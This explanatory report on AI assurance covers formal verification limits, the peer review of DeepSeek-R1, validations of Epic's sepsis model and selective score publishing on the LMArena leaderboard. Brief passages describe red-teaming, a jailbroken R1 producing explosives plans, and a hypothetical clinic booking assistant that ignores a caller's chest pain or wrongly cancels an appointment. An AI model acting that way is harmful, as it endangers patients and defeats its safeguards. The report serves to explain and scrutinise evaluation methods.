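# How frontier AI systems are checked, and how far the checks reach AI vendors and consultants

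## What AI assurance is and who stands between a model and its buyer

AI assurance means producing evidence that a claim about an AI system, or about the organisation behind it, is true, and communicating that evidence to the people who rely on it. The claim may be narrow (a chatbot stores no patient names) or broad (a company protects its most capable models from theft). The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that over 524 companies sell assurance in the British market, and acknowledges that the quality of what they sell is unclear.

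Much of the public argument about assurance concerns frontier AI systems, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable available. A small number of laboratories build these systems, and most organisations never deal with a laboratory. A school or clinic buys a product that another company has built on a laboratory's model, often because an adviser recommended it. Any evidence about the model has to pass through that company, and often the adviser, before it reaches the buyer.

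### Who does the testing

*Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, classifies checks by who carries them out. A first-party check comes from whoever provides the thing being checked, a second-party check from someone with an interest in using it, and a third-party check from someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using it. If a maker hires an outside consultant to check its system on its behalf and under its control, that is still a first-party check.

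The maker sees the most, including the training data and failures that were never made public, but it also gains the most from a good result. The buyer knows what the system has to do but rarely has the skill or access to test it properly. An outsider has less reason to skew the result but often has too little access to reach a sound one, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper recommends letting auditors see confidential material and grades the confidence an audit earns on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, collected warnings that companies paying for audits can "capture" formally independent auditors.

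### The main methods

Peer review is the oldest method. Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, its editors ask other researchers in the field to look for errors, missing comparisons and conclusions that go beyond the data. Reviewers mostly work from the manuscript and seldom rerun the experiments.

Benchmarking puts a system through a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare two systems. It is easy to repeat. A score means less if the test questions were in the training data, and it describes only the tasks in the set.

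In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail, for example by posing as confused customers, hiding instructions in documents, or asking indirectly for something forbidden. The NTIA reserves the term for outside researchers, though companies also run red teams of their own staff. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that none does, because the next attacker may be better.

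A formal evaluation is an assessment against written criteria that ends in a stated conclusion, such as "meets requirement 4 but fails requirement 7". It may draw on benchmark scores and red-team findings. Despite the name, it does not involve mathematical proof.

### What mathematics can prove

Benchmarks and red teams test only some inputs, while formal verification aims to cover all of them. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the task as showing that, for a system *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a property *ψ*, *ψ(f(x))* holds for every *x* in *X*. This works for ordinary software but takes a lot of effort. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, and its proofs run to about 165,000 lines, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026). Language models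 have recently reduced that effort by proposing proofs. A conventional checking program rejects a proof if any step fails, so nobody has to trust the model. However, the checker cannot detect that someone specified the wrong property.

Proofs about neural networks usually cover only small changes to a given input. A typical one shows that a network's label for a single photograph stays the same when every pixel varies slightly. Even this is NP-complete for a common type of network, so in practice a method guaranteed to reach an answer may need time that grows exponentially with the network's size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the state of the art as of July 2026. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. That rate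 is impressive, but the problems were small. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The set also included two image-classifying transformers, the design behind today's language models, but their proposers had cut them to two and three layers to make verification feasible. The sentence-classification task used networks of about 4,000 parameters that sort text into two classes.

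None of this extends to the general behaviour of a frontier model. One obstacle is the number of possible inputs. If a model reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^50 possible messages just ten units long. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, note that a verifier with access only to a model's inputs and outputs may have to try every one. Their method, which looks for more structure, covers a single-layer transformer. A deeper obstacle is that nobody has a formula for "gives sound advice". *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the related point that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to use.

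Connecting a model to tools makes its safety harder to verify. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that no algorithm can predict in general whether an agent will run the equivalent of a given dangerous program. Limiting memory and running time makes the question computable, but still intractable. A proof about one particular system may still be possible. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) argues that such a proof protects people only if certain conditions hold, including that the checker is sound, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the model in the proof matches the system in use. In the meantime, proof can help with the software that serves language models to users. Donaldson's current project, Keystone, aims to prove that this software computes exactly the function that the model's weights define. Even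 if it succeeds, that function may still give a patient a wrong answer.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

So a buyer depends on evidence from samples, and that evidence is specific to the conditions in which it was gathered. An invented example shows how quickly those conditions change.

A laboratory trains a general-purpose language model. It runs benchmarks, brings in a red team and publishes results showing that the model does well on medical questions and refuses to prescribe drugs. Those results are for one version of the model, tested under the laboratory's settings and without access to anyone's calendar.

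A vendor builds a booking assistant for clinics on that model. It does no training of its own. It writes a page of instructions that the model receives before every conversation (offer the earliest slot, keep answers short, never discuss symptoms) and connects the model to a calendar and a text-message service. The instruction about symptoms may lead the model to ignore a caller's chest pain, which it would have flagged under the laboratory's settings. With access to the calendar, the model can also act on its mistakes. The laboratory's red team never tested whether the model would cancel a man's appointment for a caller who claims to be his wife, because there was no appointment to cancel. Testing the calendar software separately doesn't help much either. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are provably safe alone can act unsafely in a group, so the vendor should test the assembled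 product. Suppose it does so with 500 practice calls against a demonstration calendar.

Next comes a consultant, who leaves the software unchanged but turns the vendor's claim of "98% of practice calls booked correctly" into "suitable for a practice like yours". ISO/IEC has separate terms for the evidence behind these two claims. Verification confirms that a claim about past results is true, while validation confirms that a specific intended use is plausible. The consultant's claim needs validation, which requires facts that the vendor never gathered, such as which languages the clinic's patients speak and whether the clinic means to put the assistant on its out-of-hours line. A consultant who earns a commission on the sale has a reason not to look for those facts.

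The clinic then buys the assistant and connects its real calendar, which has double-booked Mondays, two doctors with the same surname, and an unwritten rule that one of them sees no new patients on Fridays. The demonstration calendar had none of these, so the vendor measured its 98% on data unlike the clinic's.

Six months later the laboratory retires the model version, and the vendor switches to its successor. The clinic has changed nothing, but every test so far was run on the old model. The successor may beat the old model on every benchmark and still follow the vendor's page of instructions differently. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds. They also argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying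 model. However, their proposal covers developers of frontier systems and leaves out companies that only deploy or integrate them, such as the booking vendor and the consultant.

### Why the buyer's ignorance matters

The clinic could in principle redo the tests itself, but a small clinic has no radiology department to do the work, and even expert buyers find it hard. Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, a professor of management, and her colleagues spent more than 11 months watching a leading US hospital evaluate five AI tools for radiology. She reports in the Smith School of Business' *With AI, It's Still a Buyer Beware World* that the hospital's specialists did not at first know which questions to ask. When the specialists tested the tools on their own labelled images, the results often conflicted with the claimed accuracy figures.

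The economist George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), named after the American word for bad used cars, shows what such ignorance does to a market. Suppose half the booking assistants on sale are good and half are poor. A good one is worth £10,000 a year to a clinic and costs its vendor £7,000 to provide, because the vendor pays for testing and support. A poor one is worth £2,000 and costs £1,000. A clinic that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, £6,000. At that price the good vendor loses £1,000 on every sale, so it leaves the market. Clinics realise that only poor assistants remain, and the price falls to £2,000 or less. Each good assistant would have created £3,000 of value, but none are sold. If a share *q* of the assistants is good, a clinic will pay up to £2,000 + £8,000*q*, so good vendors stay only if *q* is at least 62.5%.

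A credible check solves this problem. If it costs £1,000 and only good assistants pass, the good vendor can charge up to £10,000 against costs of £8,000. But if poor vendors can buy the same certificate, clinics go back to paying the average. If every vendor also needs the certificate to sell, good vendors survive only if they make up at least 75% of the market, so a lax check is worse than no check. Brundage and colleagues see the same mechanism among frontier developers, where careful developers spend more but less careful ones can make similar claims.

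Akerlof's car buyer learns the car is bad when it breaks down, and the dealer's reputation suffers when the buyer tells the neighbours. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for things whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use, such as a repair that may never have been necessary. The booking assistant is partly a credence good. The clinic can see whether the diary fills up, but it may not notice when the assistant gives a caller with an urgent symptom an appointment for next week. If that happens in one call out of 1,000, then at 100 calls a day over 250 working days it affects 25 callers a year, and the clinic hears only about those who complain or whose harm somebody traces back to the call. At that rate, the vendor's 500 practice calls had a 61% chance (0.999^500) of including no such failure.

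Advice is a purer case, since the clinic never learns how different advice would have turned out. Software that scores job applicants is another, because the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Murray, in *How to spot real value in AI*, relays an example from the Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan, in which experimenters added a bookshelf to the background of an applicant's video and got a radically different score. An employer sees only one version of each video, so it can't make that comparison.

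### Attestation, certification and accreditation

When buyers cannot judge a product themselves and reputation forms slowly or not at all, they look for someone else's signature, and it matters what that signature covers. ISO/IEC uses "attestation" for any statement, following a review of the evidence, that a thing meets specified requirements. If the vendor makes the statement about its own product, ISO/IEC calls it a "declaration". Accountants use "attestation" more narrowly, for an auditor's signed opinion on an organisation's statements about itself. Software buyers usually meet the term in this narrower sense, for example in SOC 2, a common report on a company's security controls in which the vendor describes its controls and the auditor gives an opinion on the description.

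Certification is a third party's statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. How useful a certificate is depends on the standard. A management system certificate, for instance, covers how a company organises its work, and a well-organised company can still sell a booking assistant that confuses two doctors with the same surname.

Accreditation is a formal finding that a certifier, testing laboratory or inspector is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, makes these findings. A clinic that receives a certificate can therefore ask which standard it refers to and whether the certifier is accredited for that standard. For AI, the certifier is often not accredited. In September 2025 the UK government found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates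 of competence in AI assurance, and it judged the market too immature to benefit fully from accreditation. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) closed on 1 January 2026, and the notice above its *What is certification?* (2021) now directs readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

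## Peer review: DeepSeek-R1 and a hospital sepsis tool

In peer review, authors usually have to answer reviewers' objections before a journal publishes their paper. Language models largely went without peer review until September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a paper on DeepSeek-R1, a model from a company in Hangzhou, China. R1 was probably the first major language model to be peer reviewed, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Scientific American's reprint of *Nature*'s own news story.

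### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first posted their account in January 2025, without referees. It describes a way of teaching a model to reason by trial and error. The team started from a base model that had learned to continue text, and gave it questions with known answers, many of them in mathematics and programming. The model produced a group of answers to each question, and a simple program rewarded each answer, for instance with 1 if the final number matched the reference and 0 if it did not. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its "advantage":

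*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one answer in four is right, the right answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. The training includes no demonstrations of how to reason. This training alone raised the average score of an experimental model called R1-Zero from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so the team built R1 by adding a few thousand readable examples and further rounds of training.

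The recipe was simple enough for other laboratories to try, which became important when people began to doubt DeepSeek's account.

### What changed after review

Scientific American names one of the referees, Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, the platform that distributes R1. It reports that, in response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. The January 2025 version and the revised text differ on all these points.

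The earlier version emphasized an "aha moment" partway through training, when the model wrote "Wait, wait" in the middle of an algebra problem and started again. Guo and colleagues presented this as part of the model's "self-evolution". The revised text is drier and explains that human annotators rewrote some of the model's reasoning in a conversational, first-person style, and a language model then produced more in the same style. This is partly why R1 tends to write "I" when it works through a problem. Guo and colleagues now warn that the style may lead people to trust the model more than they should, and that it mostly reflects the team's own engineering.

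They also break down the questions in the trial-and-error stage by type: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science, 15,000 logic puzzles and 66,000 general requests. They left out mathematical proofs because these are difficult to mark.

The change on safety is larger. The January version's contents page lists no safety section. The revised version has a safety statement and a supplement with tests in several languages and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The authors rate R1's own safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rate it higher when a separate "risk control system" is running. They concede that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. The moderate rating is the relevant one for a vendor that downloads R1 and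 adds no filter of its own.

At least one score also changed. R1-Zero's AIME result is 71.0% in the January version and 77.9% in a table in the revised version, while R1's result is 79.8% in both. It is unclear whether a referee influenced the change.

### What the referees could not check

DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper, so readers must partly take the company's word in the best-known dispute about R1. In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, which can save a lot of computing. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from those models. In the revised paper, the team adds that the base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but the team says it did not include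 them on purpose.

A referee can judge whether this account is plausible but cannot test from the manuscript whether it is true. Tunstall said he could not be 100% sure. He put more weight on other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work, which suggested that DeepSeek's recipe performs well enough without copying. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication", praise that also fairly describes the limit of what a publication can show. The assurance from the replications did not come from peer review, because the reviewed version had only just appeared and the other laboratories must have worked from the January text, which no referee had seen.

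The paper's supplement lists the cost of training R1 as $294,000, which excludes about $6 million spent on the base model. The line under Scientific American's headline rounds the figure to $300,000 and gives it as the cost of the whole model. Referees could ask what the figure covered, but they could not confirm it because they do not audit a company's accounts.

Anyone can download and test R1, because DeepSeek released its weights (the model's parameters). But a clinic that uses a product built on R1 cannot easily tell whether the vendor runs those weights or an altered copy, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further training can weaken the model's safeguards. A review of one version also does not carry over to later ones. The R1 paper was published eight months after it was first posted, and by then users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times.

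### Reports that no journal reviews

Developers usually publish their own reports when they release a model. They choose the tests and comparisons, and no editor can make them add a section on safety. Sun thinks other firms should follow DeepSeek's example. Tunstall welcomed the precedent because outsiders struggle to tell whether a system is risky when developers don't normally share this kind of information. But a company has reasons to hesitate, since eight months is a long wait for a product it may replace within the year, and good referees tend to ask about things it regards as trade secrets. Some developers' reports now get outside scrutiny in other ways. For example, METR, an independent evaluator, published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026.

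Journals also have no agreed standard for what to demand of a paper like this. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, an AI governance specialist who wrote a critical commentary on the R1 paper recalls being both excited and uneasy when it was published, and wondering what criteria should apply when a large model is presented as a scientific achievement. Medical researchers have a reporting guideline for their own prediction models, called TRIPOD+AI. Rules for a general-purpose model are harder to write because nobody can list in advance what people will use it for.

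Peer review also depends on the supply of reviewers. The server arXiv, where researchers post papers before a journal has accepted them, does not referee submissions. Its moderators make a much lighter check, and even that is under strain. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and Times Higher Education reported that they rose again in October, to 42,152.

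The cap reflects the load on moderators, and refereeing takes far more work per paper. If three referees each spent five hours on every one of September's papers, the reviews would take about 600,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for some 3,800 people. A leading laboratory would probably still find willing referees for its best model, but the maker of a booking assistant for clinics would have a harder time.

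### A sepsis alarm already in use

Journals also review studies of products that customers already have. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, and doctors often cannot diagnose it with certainty while it is developing. Epic Systems, whose software serves 56% of US hospitals and health systems, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

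Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The data came from three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

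*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Because Michigan Medicine used the model, this was a second-party check in ISO/IEC's terms, and *JAMA Internal Medicine* then put the study through peer review. The team reviewed the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those hospitalisations. The researchers then examined the model's predictions, excluding alerts that came after a clinician had already acted.

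### Sensitivity, precision and area under the curve

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the study found a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a precision of 12%, at a threshold within the range that Epic suggested. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are correct.

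In 1,000 hospitalisations like Michigan's, about 66 involve sepsis. The model raises an alert in 181, of which 22 are correct and 159 are false, and it misses the other 44 cases of sepsis. Overall accuracy is misleading here because most patients do not have sepsis. The model classifies about 80% of hospitalisations correctly, but one that never raised an alert would classify 93% correctly. Precision also depends heavily on how common the condition is. In a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 4%.

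All of these figures change with the threshold, so researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC). They plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area beneath the line. The result equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's documents put the model's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, while Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

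Doctors treat many sepsis patients promptly without any alert, so a better measure of the alarm's value is how many patients it caught whose treatment was late. They also found that the model picked out only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all the sepsis cases. For every 1,000 hospitalisations, the model raised 181 alerts, and about five were for such patients.

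### Why Epic's figures were higher

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explained the gap in accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when. It also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. Excluding alerts that came after a clinician had acted removes that advantage.

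Singh and Epic disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, but Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong. A hospital could not have settled the disagreement from an AUC on an information sheet.

Epic's reply, reported by Healthcare IT News, was about the alert threshold, which cannot explain the fall in AUC to 0.63. A lower threshold lets a hospital catch more cases if staff accept more false alarms, but it does not change the AUC. A better defence is that Michigan was only one site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later studies elsewhere found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's figures were therefore attainable, but a hospital had no good reason to assume it would match them.

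### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different statistical method, addresses the earlier criticisms and lets each hospital tune the model on data from its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The researchers who later tested the new version cite a February 2025 Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic staff as their source for the figures.

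*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, starting when each one switched to the new version. Two of the researchers, Andrew Wong and Singh, had also worked on the 2021 study. This time the vendor's claim held up. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

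For comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases. The table converts their results into approximate counts per 1,000 patients. The first row comes from the 2021 study, which used a different sepsis definition and threshold, so it is only a rough guide to how much the model improved.

| Model and site | With sepsis | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
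|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan (2018–19) | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 |
| Revised, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 165 |
| Revised, Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
| Revised, Emory (Georgia) | 35 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| Revised, MetroHealth (Ohio) | 18 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

Even the better model raises far more false alarms than true ones, and the sites differ widely. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases in Michigan, while Emory could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

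The Michigan row also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour but had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as missed, the alarm caught 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%, though some of them were probably ill enough on arrival for doctors to notice without help.

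The counts above treat a patient as caught if any score before the onset of sepsis passed the threshold, even one from days earlier. But a nurse who receives an alert wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and precision to between 2% and 4%. Staff would have to handle 24 to 69 alerts for each case of sepsis.

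The true figures could be somewhat lower still. The researchers counted a patient as having suspected sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, so a false alarm could be counted as a correct prediction. The researchers point out that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. They did not measure whether the new model saved lives.

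### How late the evidence came

The Michigan study, which described itself as the first independent validation of the original model, appeared about three years after that model went on the market. The revised model was tested in an emergency department in a 2025 study, three years after its release. Two of the researchers on that study also worked on the four-site study published in February 2026. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were already using the new version. A journal can publish a poor result, but it cannot withdraw a product or make hospitals read the paper. Four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version.

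These studies don't measure how often AI products are peer reviewed, but Epic's model was an unusually good candidate. Hundreds of hospitals used it, some of which employ researchers, and its scores were stored in the same records as the diagnoses, so a research team could compare the two without asking Epic for data. A small vendor's booking assistant has none of these advantages. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the sepsis model on its own patients, though they note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

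## Benchmarking: how a public leaderboard ranks models

On the best-known chatbot leaderboard, visitors write their own prompts and vote on the answers, whereas most benchmarks use set questions and an answer key. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it as a free website in April 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena, later changed to LMArena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. They argued that a live test is closer to real use than a fixed one, and that new questions are harder to leak.

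### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers under the names "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that the models' real names appear only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation.

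Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the form familiar from chess ratings, called Elo, it reads:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' ratings. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or 0.562, and A's chance of winning is 1/1.562, or 64%. With a 200-point lead, it is 76%. A computer finds the ratings that would have made the votes people cast most likely. The Arena at first reported Elo scores, which in chess are updated after each game, and then switched to this method because it gives better statistical estimates.

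The method can rank two models even if voters have never compared them directly. If voters prefer A to B in 64% of votes and B to C in 64%, A is rated 200 points above C. This assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs, which may not be true.

Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison of two models released in September 2026, lists Arena web-development leaderboard ratings of 1797 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 1762 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The formula predicts that voters would prefer Astra's work 55% of the time. The ratings do not show whether either model's web pages work.

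Each rating also has a margin of error, which shrinks as votes come in. Chiang and colleagues proposed a cautious ranking in which a model drops one place only for each rival whose margin lies entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. The order of the list alone doesn't show these ties.

### The best of 27

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose that they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. They found that some companies had tested several unreleased versions of a model on the site under anonymous names and published only the score of the version they chose. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants, plus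 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested 10 on the main site, and academic laboratories tested none.

Publishing only the highest-rated variant inflates scores even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's measured rating is its true rating plus random error, so the company publishes the variant with the most favorable error. For 27 equally good variants with normally distributed errors, the highest measured rating is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true rating.

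After *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. Near 50%, each rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points, so the rating's standard error is roughly 347/√*n* points, or 11 after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The table treats the opponents' ratings as known.

| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess in points, 1,000 votes each | Excess in points, 3,000 votes each |
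|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A 22-point lead would mean winning 53% of votes instead of 50%. That small difference in quality can move a model several places where many models have similar ratings. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069 with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models in between.

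LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, but the criticism is that a company can gain an advantage from such noise by discarding its lower score.

LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. As LMArena notes, the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, a little below the 14 in the table.

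LMArena adds that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. When variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, but it reflects only what Arena voters prefer. Singh and colleagues also warn that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

### Who gets the votes

Votes and prompts are valuable to a developer because they show what people ask and which answers they like. A company that runs its own model for the Arena sees every prompt the model receives, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to ask for a 20% share. Developers also get more prompts when the site shows their models more often. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of all battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4%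 of all the data and Google 19.2%.

Singh and colleagues also tested how much training on Arena data helps a model. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result does not show a gain on the Arena itself. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between the two. That makes a gain on the Arena likely, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained specifically to do well on the test.

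One dispute is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena said the paper put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard and that the true share was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. They list models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

It is harder to settle whether big companies got special treatment. LMArena maintains that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it published its rules in March 2024. It points out that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI. But a rule open to everyone still favours providers that know about it and have many variants to submit. LMArena also confirms that it shows the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience. Chiang and colleagues had designed the site to favour pairs of models where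 one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most.

### What LMArena agreed to change

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants a company can test at once, for example at three. LMArena announced milder measures. It would state that every provider may test several variants, and if a company had tested more than 10 in parallel, LMArena would label the published score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after release. It would also mark retired models, which addresses another complaint in the paper, that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles while the official list of retired models had 47 names.

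New votes help because the company did not use them to choose the model. If 27 variants each had 3,000 votes before release and the winner then collects 3,000 more, the average overstatement of its score falls from 13 points to about 6. However, the label would not show how many variants a company discarded or how they scored. LMArena's policy is still to publish results only for models the public can use.

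A version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its abstract attributes the 27 variants to "one provider", whereas the original named Meta.

### Whose preferences count

Even a leaderboard free of selection effects would measure only what its voters like. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with experts' votes, but 77% of the conversations were in English and the voters were whoever chose to visit the site. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) argues that an average ranking assumes everyone wants the same thing. Suppose 60% of voters like detailed answers and choose model A four times out of five, while the other 40% like short answers and choose model B four times out of five. A wins 56% of all votes and leads by 42 rating points, but B is the better choice for a clinic whose patients need short answers to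 read on their phones.

### Whether a test measures what it names

Fixed benchmarks have a similar problem, because a test called "reasoning" may measure something else. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53% offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

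These percentages are approximate because most of the papers had one expert reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that had two (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

AIME, the mathematics competition DeepSeek used to measure R1's progress, is a sound exam but can be a misleading benchmark. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers, which are the kind accountants and engineers usually face. Bean and colleagues view GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, more favourably. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics but a less clear test of "logical reasoning", since a model can also fail by misreading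 the question.

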